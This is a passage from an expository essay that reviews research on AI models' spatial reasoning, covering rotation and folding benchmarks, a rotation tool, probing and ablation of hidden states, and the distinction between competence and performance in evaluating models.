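*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on a wider range of tasks, all multiple choice. A program generated most of the problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Two tasks closely resemble Shepard and Feng's because they involve matching a cube with its net, the flat pattern of squares that folds into it.

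| Task | People | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a flat pattern | 90% | o1, 63% | 24% |
| Turning a stack of cubes | 79% | Llama 4 Maverick, 40% | 28% |
| Folding and punching a sheet | 94% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43% | 19% |
| Choosing the net of a cube | 75% | o1, 34% | 20% |
| Choosing the cube that a net makes | 73% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41% | 26% |

A text-only model that couldn't see the pictures got 35% on the task of turning a stack of cubes, so it isn't clear that even the model with the best score was turning the stacks. The human scores may be high because they come from eight graduate students in engineering and computer science, whom the researchers chose for their strong spatial skills. The students had unlimited time but no scratch paper.

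Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, found a much smaller gap between people and models on a different rotation task. Participants see two views of a stack of objects, a quarter turn or a half turn apart, and say how many objects are visible in the second but not in the first. In results from July 2026, people answered 46.4% of the quarter-turn questions correctly. The eight models ranged from 3.5% for GLM-4.6V-Flash to 40.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

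The gap is small mostly because of how people had to answer. When they chose from five coloured pictures showing which objects were visible in only one view, instead of giving a number, they were right 96.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.7% in this format, and no other model scored above 30%. Guessing would give 20%. People could evidently match the two views but had trouble producing an exact count. Part of the models' instructions for the multiple-choice version named the wrong view, which may have lowered their scores somewhat but is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

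Guessing also seems to raise scores on the counting version. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that could count all the objects in a stack only 2% of the time, scored 25.7% on quarter turns, well above the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, possibly by often answering with a common small number. The question also supplies both views, so the solver never has to imagine the stack from a new side. This makes it a weaker test of mental rotation than its name suggests.

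Newer models may do better. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on questions about rotation in 20 scenes, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 70% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If there were 83 questions, as the percentages suggest, GPT-6 Astra got only two more right than Gemini. The questions seem to be about movement in a scene rather than the shape of a turned object, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do with stacks of cubes.

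### A tool that does the turning

If a model fails a rotation problem only because it can't hold a three-dimensional shape and turn it, a tool that does both should fix the failure. Hayashi and Hirata tested this in June 2026 in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, using problems from SpatialViz-Bench. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three other stacks, and the solver has to find the one that isn't a rotation of the original. The stacks are simple, with at most two levels.

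The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a program that stored a three-dimensional model of every stack. GPT-5.2 could send a command such as "left:30", and the program would turn the chosen stack 30 degrees to the left and return a picture of it. GPT-5.2 had to use at least five rounds but could take as many more as it needed. The table shows the results for different versions of the test.

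| Version | What GPT-5.2 still had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | read the shapes, turn them and compare them | 50% |
| Turns on request | choose the turns and compare the views | 50–62.5% |
| Full circle of views | find a matching view among many | 52.5% |
| Reset to a standard view | compare pictures taken from the same side | 85–97.5% |

The set contains only 40 problems, so 50% is 20 correct answers and 62.5% is 25. Guessing would give about 13. With 40 problems, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 65%. The result for turns on request covers ten runs, none of which scored below the result without the tool, so the tool may have helped a little. But repeating the same 40 problems can't show how the model would do on others. The full circle of views had only one run.

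The human score of 79% that Hayashi and Hirata use for comparison may also come from a different set of problems. The SpatialViz-Bench scores for this task are in steps of 1.25 percentage points, which implies a set of 80 problems. Without the tool, other models did worse than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Pro scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.5%, neither clearly better than guessing. With the tool, the later GPT-5.4 scored between 45% and 52%.

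When the program turns the stacks on request, GPT-5.2 no longer has to remember a shape or calculate how it will look once turned, but it still has to decide which way to turn the shape and recognise a match. The full circle of views was meant to remove the need to plan by letting the model ask for a long series of pictures and look for a match. Some planning is still needed, because a circle in one direction may never pass through the right view.

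The researchers had built matching stacks in the same coordinate system, so resetting them showed them from exactly the same side, and GPT-5.2 only had to find the picture that differed. Its 34 to 39 correct answers out of 40 show that it could compare simple stacks once they were lined up, but not that it could line them up itself.

### What the tool couldn't supply

Hayashi and Hirata conclude that GPT-5.2 lacks basic perceptual abilities. In their view, it can't reliably judge depth, recognize that two pictures show one object in motion, or predict how an object will look after a small turn. They add that it falls back on reasoning in words instead of examining images closely.

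They support this with smaller tests. In one, GPT-5.2 saw pictures of a stack before and after a 15-degree turn and had to name the direction. It was right for one direction out of six. In another, it had up to 12 rounds with the tool to turn one stack until it matched another, and it succeeded with 14 of 80 pairs. VGGT, a vision system trained to work out camera positions, found the correct turn for 41 of the same pairs. VGGT is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, so the researchers think the failures come from how models are trained, not from the type of network. Four image generators also failed to draw a stack after a 30-degree turn and returned the original picture.

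The diagnosis fits these results, but other explanations fit some of them too. The test of small turns had only six trials, and two of the wrong answers were the opposite of the correct ones, "right" for left and "up" for down. A model would make this mistake if it described the camera's movement instead of the object's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other wrong answers weren't opposites and a fuller description of the turns didn't help.

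GPT-5.2 may also have used the tool badly. The researchers never saw it turn a stack until it matched another and then confirm the match. It mostly used the new views to describe the stacks in words, such as a flat square of four cubes with a fifth below one corner. Telling it to look for a match directly didn't raise its score above 62.5%. Relying on descriptions could be a poor strategy that is hard to change with a prompt, or a sensible response to pictures that the model can't compare well.

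A rotation tool can work when the problem is simpler. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, asked models whether two letter-like shapes at different angles were the same or mirror images. With tools for cropping and rotating images, o3 was almost always right. A flat letter turns in only one plane and stays fully in view, whereas a stack of cubes can turn about three axes, and every turn hides some faces and exposes others. This suggests that the difficulty with cubes lies partly in searching through many possible turns and keeping track of parts that disappear. The comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models.

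The form of the tool's output may also matter. *World2Mind* (2026) reports that a toolkit that gives models structured information about a scene improved GPT-5.2's performance on rotation questions by 19.5%. It attributes the improvement to logical deduction from that information. This would make sense if GPT-5.2 has more trouble with pictures than with reasoning about space. However, those questions are about scenes seen from several positions, not stacks of cubes.

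Some models may not read the original shape correctly. Rim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 counted the objects in a stack correctly 8% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Even for stacks of four to eight objects, the models averaged 31.5% and people 95.5%. A model that misreads a shape will get the rotated version wrong even if it is good at rotation. Giving each object its own colour raised three models from around 15% to between 21% and 24%, so telling the objects apart was only part of the difficulty. Many of these stacks are more complicated than Hayashi and Hirata's, but misreading the shape could explain some failures without any special problem in perceiving motion.

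Wang and colleagues classified the errors of four models on SpatialViz-Bench. Almost 60% involved either misreading the picture or transforming the shape wrongly, and another 23% involved a poor method. Two people classified the errors with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four models, which makes the exact percentages less reliable. The results at least suggest that perception isn't the only problem. The folding tests also suggest this, since o3 solved only a quarter of the problems presented as text, where it had no picture to misread.

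A direct test would give the model numbers instead of pictures. Each cube in a stack can be written as three coordinates, and a quarter turn about the vertical axis sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*y*, *x*, *z*). A stack has only 24 orientations in which its cubes line up with the axes, so a model could work through them all in writing. If it solved the problems this way but failed with pictures, the problem would be perception. If it also failed with numbers, the problem would be in rotating the stack or searching through the orientations. Hayashi and Hirata's experiments all used pictures, so they can't separate these possibilities.

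### Whether larger turns are harder for models

To look for Shepard and Metzler's pattern in models, Budny and colleagues compared people with vision-language models of the GPT-4o generation on 3,744 pairs of letter-like shapes at angles from 0 to 350 degrees. As the angle grew, people took longer and made somewhat more mistakes. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply, especially beyond 75 degrees. For angles up to 90 degrees, the longer people took, the less accurate the models tended to be, with a correlation of −0.88.

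The researchers conclude that people take more steps for harder turns, while models can't process an image step by step in the same way. The result shows that people and models find the same turns difficult. But models may do badly at large angles because most of the letters in their training images were upright. A system that compared each shape with stored upright examples would also get worse as the shape tilted, without rotating anything. To test this, researchers could train a model on letters at every angle equally often and see whether it still did worse at large angles.

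The pattern also varies between models and tasks. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about another person's point of view. On one type of question, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 40% when the two viewpoints were similar and 75% when they were nearly opposite. Another model's accuracy hardly changed with the angle. In the counting version of Spatial-IQ, all eight models did slightly worse on half turns than on quarter turns, by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points, while people did about equally well on both. Two angles are too few to show a steady trend, and that task doesn't require turning a shape from a single view.

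Accuracy on folding problems usually falls as the number of folds increases. Yilmaz and colleagues also gave models a picture of the open sheet and asked them to find the folds and punches that would produce it. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of these problems with one fold, 13% with two, 4% with three and none with four. For o3 the figures were 9%, 20%, 6% and 3%. People attempted similar problems in this format, but never with more than two steps, so it isn't known whether their accuracy would fall as quickly.

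A drop in accuracy with extra folds is weak evidence about the format of a representation, because every method has to deal with the folds one by one. A system that gets each fold right 80% of the time, and has to get all of them right, will solve 64% of problems with two folds and 41% with four, whether it uses pictures, coordinates or words. The effect of the angle of rotation is more informative, because a larger angle means more work for a system that turns a shape gradually but not for one that uses the rotation formula.

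Counting reasoning tokens would therefore be a better test than accuracy alone. Researchers could give a model the same shapes at many angles, as both pictures and coordinates, and count the tokens it writes before each correct answer. If the count rose steadily with the angle, the model would resemble people in one important respect, even if it did the rotation entirely in words. These studies measured accuracy but not the length of the reasoning.

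## Whether models use the information they hold

A model can get a question wrong even though its hidden states contain the answer. This possibility came up in an online discussion of the H-Test, which includes a task of sorting texts by whether they contain a stray capital letter. One reader examined the lists of numbers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, stores for each token. The reader averaged the lists for tokens that start with a capital and subtracted the average of the rest, which gave a direction from lower case to upper case. The reader then plotted every token's position along this direction as evidence that such models do represent capitals.

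One of the test's creators asked in reply how having a representation of capitals differs from using it to solve the task. The creator also pointed out that Mistral's vocabulary probably has separate tokens for "Cat" and "cat", so a difference between their numbers might have little to do with sorting sentences. Another weakness of the plot is that the reader found the direction using the same tokens it was then tested on, so even a random split of the vocabulary would have produced some separation. Mistral very likely stores something about capitals, but the plot can't show what the model does with it.

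### Information, format and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions about any internal state. Does it carry information? Is the information useful for the system's goals? Is it in a format the rest of the system could use? Does the system actually use it?

A state can carry information that is useless for a given task or hard to extract. A rat in a maze may have a state that carries information about the texture of the walls, which would help it climb out but not find the exit. The signals that leave a person's eye contain what the brain needs to recognise a cat, but the brain must process them much further before it can easily separate cats from dogs. A state can also carry useful information in a convenient format and still have no effect on behaviour.

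Researchers mean different things by "representation". In the loosest sense, any state that carries information about capitals represents them. A stricter sense requires that the system could use the information, and the strictest requires that it does use it. Baker and colleagues don't rank these senses, because each suits a different purpose. An engineer building a detector for capitals on top of Mistral needs the model to hold the information, but not to use it. But someone who wants to know why Mistral sorted a sentence wrongly needs to know what information it used. Yetman's requirement that a representation help cause behaviour fits the strictest sense.

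### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe shows that researchers can get information out of a model, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes several ways it can mislead them about the model itself. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property it is meant to detect. For example, common words tend to be different parts of speech from rare ones, so a probe for parts of speech could succeed by detecting how common a word is. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a probe for grammatical categories may recognise individual words and learn the category of each. Similarly, a probe for capitals might be detecting names.

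A powerful probe can also find patterns in noise. The usual safeguard, which *Before the Choice* (2026) traces to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well, its success with the real ones means little. Even a probe that passes this check may have found information the model doesn't need for its task. *Before the Choice* cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately detected properties that made no difference to the model's task.

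In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found in a model and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property need not match how much the property matters to the task. Newer models show the same mismatch. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could recover which broader category a thing belongs to in all four models tested. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the hidden states along the directions the probes found often only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

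A model can also use a hidden state from which a probe can read little, so a failed probe doesn't show that the state is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects in a picture. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states for the objects with ones from another picture changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

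### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Some of the clearest examples of apparently unused information come from questions that a model gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's last layer, using trials on which the model had given the wrong value from about 50 candidates. The probe found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

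*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical cases written by physicians. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B scored a hazardous case higher than a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The gap is probably real, but subtracting the percentages gives a misleading estimate of its size because they measure different things. A system that raises the alarm only at very high scores can rank every hazardous case above every harmless one and still miss half the hazards. The comparison is also uneven because the probe had learned from labelled cases.

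Information that a probe finds in a model's hidden states may also be present in the scores the model gives to possible answers, even when its answers are often wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gave models some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But a model scores each possible word before it outputs one, and the difference between this model's scores for "yes" and "no" was a good guide to whether the conclusion followed. That difference had a ranking score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

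Both results can be true if, for example, the score for "yes" is 4 points above the score for "no" when the conclusion follows and 1 point above it when it doesn't. The model will answer "yes" every time, although a cutoff of 2.5 points would separate the two cases perfectly. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the model couldn't judge arguments at all, while one who used only a probe might think the information was available only in the model's internal states. Checking the output scores is easy and should come before either conclusion.

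### Predicting how text reads upside down

The test behind the earlier finding about upside-down text makes it possible to study this gap with shapes. Wang and colleagues used strings made from six characters, b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, which a half turn changes into one another. A b becomes a q, a d becomes a p, a 6 becomes a 9, and each of these changes also works in reverse. The turn reverses the order of the string as well. For 6dq9, the result is easy to work out:

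1. Reversing the order gives 9qd6.
2. Turning each character changes 9 to 6, q to b, d to p, and 6 to 9.
3. The string now reads 6bp9.

The test has 342 strings of one to five characters. Nine open models read each string from an image, read it again from an image turned upside down, and tried to predict the upside-down reading from the original image. Six also tried to predict it from typed text.

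| Model | Read original | Read turned | Predicted from image | Predicted from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 2.0% | not tested |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.2% | 89.8% | 2.0% | not tested |
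| Gemma3-4B | 23.7% | 24.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.2% | 12.6% | 1.2% | not tested |

Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B could hardly read the images, so their failure to predict from them isn't surprising. The other seven models read nearly everything, yet the best predicted only 21 of the 342 strings correctly. The models did just as badly with typed text, so trouble reading images can't explain this. Gemma3-4B read every typed string correctly and still predicted only 1.2% of them.

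Some of the correct predictions may have been accidental. Strings such as 69 and dp look the same after a half turn. The test includes all 36 two-character strings, and six of them are like this, so a model that always repeated the original string would score at least 1.8%. Four of the models scored between 2.0% and 2.3%.

The published mistakes suggest that models often did only half of the task. Asked about 6b, several answered b6, which reverses the order but doesn't turn the characters upside down, as the correct answer, q9, does. These models seem to have treated a question about shape as a question about spelling, as GPT-4 did when it judged whether RADAR was symmetrical.

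Wang and colleagues tried four other wordings of the prompt. One explained that a half turn reverses the order of the characters and rotates each one, but the best score with this wording was 3.2%. The prompt didn't say what each character turns into, and many of the published answers for the single letter q were just "q". The researchers didn't separately ask what a q looks like upside down, so the models may have lacked this fact or failed to apply it.

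The test also gave the models little chance to work the problem out, because every prompt asked for only the final string. Most of the models were small, with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model that can write out the three steps might well do the task easily, so these scores are evidence only about what small models can predict without writing out the steps.

The same models also tried 68 pictures that show something different when upside down. They identified what the turned picture showed 41% to 59% of the time when they could see it, but predicted it only 9% to 26% of the time. When they had to choose the turned version from four pictures, none did clearly better than guessing.

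### A closer look at one model's hidden states

Wang and colleagues then examined the hidden states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B just before it predicted the turned string. They compared these states with those from three other conditions, in which the model read the turned image, read it with a prompt saying that the image had been rotated, or made the prediction from typed text. The states were most similar to those from reading the turned image with the prompt about rotation. The researchers suggest that the model partly approached the state it would be in if it could see the result.

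This is possible, but the two prompts also shared wording about a 180-degree rotation. To rule out an effect of the wording, we would need to know how similar the states are when the model simply reads the *original* image with the same wording in the prompt. The researchers don't report that comparison.

They also applied the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for words, to every layer. In the late layers, the original string scored higher on average than the turned one. In most examples, the turned string never had a stable lead. They compared only these two strings, so the scores don't show whether the reversed but upright string, a common mistake in the published examples, scored higher than both.

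The researchers suggest that information about the rotation may be present but outweighed when the model forms its answer. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the model never worked out the rotated string. No one trained a probe to detect the correct string in the model's internal states or altered those states to see whether the answer changed.

### Removing a direction from a hidden state

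An ablation can test more directly whether a model uses information it holds. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether models trained on images rely on what those images taught them when a question contains only text. They tested ten models from six families.

They first looked for the direction that separates text from images inside each model. Suppose each of a model's lists had only two numbers, and the average list was (5, 7) for text and (2, 3) for images. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

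The researchers then changed each hidden state *h* at chosen layers by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *α*(*h*ᵀ*v*)*v*,

where *h*ᵀ*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and *α* sets how much of this to remove. For *h* = (10, 5) and *α* = 1:

1. *h*ᵀ*v* = 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10.
2. The part of *h* along *v* is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8).
3. Subtracting it leaves (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3).

The result no longer has a component along *v*, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. With *α* = 0.5, the rule would remove only half of that component and leave (7, 1).

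A different state, (16, 13), also becomes (4, −3) when *α* is 1. After the ablation, later layers can't distinguish two states that differed only along *v*. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably relied on that difference. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves almost all of the state unchanged.

### Navigation and logic without images

The main result comes from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together. In one task, it had to decide whether a series of written instructions leads back to the starting point. For example, someone who always faces forward and takes two steps forward, one step left, two steps back and one step right ends up where they began. In the other task, it had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)".

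When the researchers removed the direction at one early layer, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on navigation and rose by 5.6 points on logic. Removing it at a much later layer made almost no difference to navigation. In a separate run over 27 tasks, accuracy again fell most on navigation, by 20.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues call this a double dissociation, but in the stricter sense they would also need an ablation that harms logic and spares navigation. Their result rules out an ablation that damages everything equally, but not that navigation is simply easier to disrupt. To check this, they allowed for how well each model did before the ablation. In six of the seven models they compared, performance still tended to fall more on tasks with more spatial content.

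The low scores are a bigger problem. Chameleon-7B got only 42% of the yes-or-no navigation questions right before the ablation and about 14% after it, while guessing would get about 50%. A model that had lost its information about direction should score about 50%, not 14%. Zhang and colleagues accept that changes in such low scores partly reflect changes in which answers the model gives, or whether it gives a usable answer, and they base their strongest claims on other tasks.

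### Random directions and text-only models

Any change to a hidden state might do some damage, so the researchers also removed random directions. In Chameleon-7B, none of 101 random directions had as large an effect as the real one. This is a weak test, because a random direction usually contains so little of a hidden state that removing it changes little. The researchers therefore scaled the changes from 20 random directions to be as large as the real ones. Removing the real direction harmed navigation 15.2 points more than logic, while the scaled random changes harmed navigation 1.9 points less than logic on average. So the effect depends on which direction is removed, not just on how much the state changes.

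To find out whether the direction came from training on images, Zhang and colleagues removed it from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design. Its navigation score fell by only 2.0 points. They conclude that training on images introduced the effect in Chameleon. But Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information along the same direction. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B may therefore be no different from removing a random one.

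The Qwen models allow a better comparison because the developers built the vision-language versions from the text-only ones. Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered performance on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than the controls. The text-only model therefore already relied on something along this direction, and training on images probably strengthened it. This is evidence that a model can learn to represent space from text, though it doesn't show how much of the task the text-only model could do.

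### Mental rotation after the ablation

The researchers also wrote mental rotation, paper folding and perspective problems in text. Each problem had four options, so guessing should score 25%. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-32B did on 100 problems of each kind.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 78% | 23% |
| Mental rotation, hard | 61% | 15% |
| Paper folding, easy | 89% | 50% |
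| Paper folding, hard | 36% | 31% |
| Another person's viewpoint, easy | 54% | 32% |
| Another person's viewpoint, hard | 62% | 36% |

Five random directions lowered the mental rotation score by an average of 7.2 points, while the real direction lowered it by 55 points on the easy problems.

Some of these drops came from answers the model never finished. The share of finished answers fell from 77% to 40% for mental rotation and from 89% to 50% for paper folding. The folding figures match the scores on easy folding problems, which suggests the model still solved nearly every folding problem it finished. For mental rotation, the score fell further than unfinished answers alone would explain, so the ablation probably harmed the reasoning as well.

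The viewpoint problems are the best evidence because the model finished almost all of them both before and after the ablation. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B also fell from 69% to 26% on the hard viewpoint problems, close to guessing. However, the ablation hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the navigation task that gave the main result in Chameleon, so the direction evidently doesn't have the same function in every model.

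Ablating the direction also impaired recall that didn't involve positions. Qwen3-VL-32B recalled the colours and materials in a written description perfectly before the ablation, but only 29% of the time after it. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 96% on the same kind of question after the ablation, but its score fell from 96% to 44% when it had to keep track of objects that someone repainted 12 times. In these models, the direction seems to support keeping track of a described scene, including where things are.

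Zhang and colleagues use "vision-shaped" to describe representations that training on images introduced or strengthened, whatever their format. They don't claim that the models form an inner picture. Their ablations show that the models need something along this direction, but don't identify the rest of the computation or which parts of the model write and read the information.

### Where an ablation can mislead

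If an ablation has no effect, it may have removed the wrong thing. In Chameleon-30B, a larger version of the same model, seven ways of finding or removing the direction had no selective effect. The researchers first took this as a sign that the larger model no longer linked spatial reasoning to vision. They then recalculated the direction using real images fed through the model's own image system. Removing this new direction cut the navigation score by 33.6 points and left the logic score almost unchanged, so the earlier conclusion was wrong.

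An ablation can also damage more than the ability it targets. In Liquid, which its developers adapted from a text-only model, removing 50% of the direction from a group of layers left the navigation score at 44.8%, but removing 55% cut it to 8.8%. A drop this sudden suggests that the change pushed the hidden states outside the range in which the model works. In BAGEL, which can read and generate images, the ablation lowered the score on school mathematics by 53.6 points, so damage to its spatial reasoning is hard to separate from general damage.

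Restoring the removed information is a natural way to check whether a model uses it, but the result can also be ambiguous. After removing the direction from Chameleon-7B at one layer, the researchers added some of it back at the next layer and recovered 8.0 points on navigation. Adding random directions instead recovered 6.8 points on average.

Even a clear effect of an internal state on a model's behavior doesn't show what that state represents. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have known for decades which region of a frog's brain controls its attempts to catch prey, but still debate what that region represents and in what format.

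### Telling the explanations apart

If a model gives the wrong answer about how "6b" reads upside down, it may lack some information, such as the fact that a b turns into a q. Or it may have the information but not use it, or use it in a way a person wouldn't.

A probe can't easily show that a model lacks information, because the model may store it in a format the probe can't read. A simpler test is to put the information in the prompt. If a model answers correctly once the prompt lists what each character turns into, it probably lacked those facts or couldn't retrieve them, and asking for them one at a time would help to tell which. If it fails even with the list, its main problem is applying the facts.

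To show that a model holds information it doesn't use, researchers need to find, on the same questions, that a probe detects the information when the model answers wrongly and that changing the information doesn't change the answer. Zhang and colleagues come close with Emu3, a model trained on text and images. A probe could tell whether the navigation instructions ended ahead of the start or behind it 90.4% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would score 67%. Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly. The researchers conclude that its failure can't come from a missing representation.

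That conclusion seems too strong. The probe worked best at the earliest layer, before the model could have followed the instructions step by step. The probe may have added up the steps forward and back itself, since this is a simple sum. A person who ends up ahead of the start has also not returned to it, so "ahead or behind" is only part of what the question asks. Emu3 also scored far below chance, which suggests it had trouble producing a usable answer.

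If an ablation does change the answers, the model uses the information, but perhaps not as people do. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for a cup on the right. Information about the cup's position still guides the hand, but to the wrong place. A model that reverses 6b and leaves the characters upright might be making a similar mistake, by applying a rule for spelling to information it needs to treat as a shape.

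Researchers can best identify this kind of misuse by looking at errors across many related questions. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't use probes to tell rival accounts of a state apart unless they also observe behaviour in varied situations. For instance, a probe that seems to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it. They cite one such probe that was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing "not".

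Researchers could edit the hidden state that seems to carry the height of the bar in the letter H, changing it from "in the middle" to "near the top". A model that uses the height as people do should then answer that the letter no longer folds onto itself from top to bottom or looks the same after a half turn, but still folds onto itself from left to right. If only the answer about top-to-bottom folding changed, the model would be using the height for that question but not for the half-turn question, which depends on the same fact.

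## What a failed test shows about a representation

Most claims that a model lacks a representation rest on simpler evidence than an edited hidden state. Someone asks a question, the model gets it wrong, and the person concludes that the model has no idea what an H looks like. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, which people seldom state:

1. Answering the question needs a representation of the letter's shape.
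2. Nothing else stopped the model from answering correctly.
3. The failure is stable, so the model would usually fail if asked again.

The third is the easiest to check. A model that gets the fold right 80% of the time still fails one try in five, so a single wrong answer means little. It would give five wrong answers in a row only once in 3,125 sets of five tries. But asking the same question five times tests only one wording of it.

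The first assumption can fail because people can answer some questions from memory. Someone who has memorised a list of symmetrical capitals doesn't need to think about shapes, and if they memorised it wrongly, their mistakes will have nothing to do with shape. The second assumption causes the most trouble, because many things can interfere with an answer.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and most people stumble over "the cup the child the aunt visited broke was blue". That sentence follows ordinary rules (an aunt visited a child, who broke a blue cup), but it strains memory. Someone who speaks no Mandarin also fails to understand a Mandarin sentence, but because they lack the knowledge.

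Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction for machines, and gives two examples of how psychologists make it. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They might not know about gravity, or they might just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, which required no hand control. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they evidently did expect things to fall.

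The second example turned out the other way. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but that could be because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language, since signing doesn't require speech.

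Similar checks have changed how researchers interpret some failures of image-recognition networks. One network, which had to choose from a fixed set of labels, labelled a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained after such checks. Networks tested in 2018 could hardly learn to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone could find no difference in the test conditions that would explain this gap.

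### Task demands

Developmental psychologists use "task demands" to mean difficulties in a test that aren't part of the ability it is meant to measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but aren't a task demand, because working with them is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story about trains adds a task demand, because a child must also understand the story.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same abilities with more and less demanding methods in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar. To test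 reasoning, they either had the model write an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to answers they supplied. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people first think of $3.

Young children have more trouble with task demands than older ones, so Hu and Frank predicted that these demands would hurt smaller models more than larger ones. The gap between the two methods did tend to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically clear for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat, and the Pythia family was an exception on several tasks. When they tested one model at different stages of training, its abilities also appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

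Guessing could explain part of the gap in the reasoning tasks. A model that can't solve the coat puzzle can still pick the right one of two answers half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50" by luck. So we would expect a large gap in weak models even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar results are better evidence, because both methods involve a choice between the same two sentences.

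Probabilities can also help test models that can't yet follow instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how a model may be unable to answer in the format a false-belief test requires, but still give higher probabilities to the right continuations of the story.

### Underrating a model

Researchers who are careful not to read human abilities into a model may make the opposite mistake and overlook abilities it has. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of this mistake, the first of which is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing. The paper defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so the word can apply to a machine without implying that it knows anything.

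Besides task demands, too little computation can cause misleading failures. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process its hidden states repeatedly before it chooses a word. The model read about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps but had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, it favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". The model was the same in both cases, so a test that allowed only a few rounds would have underrated it.

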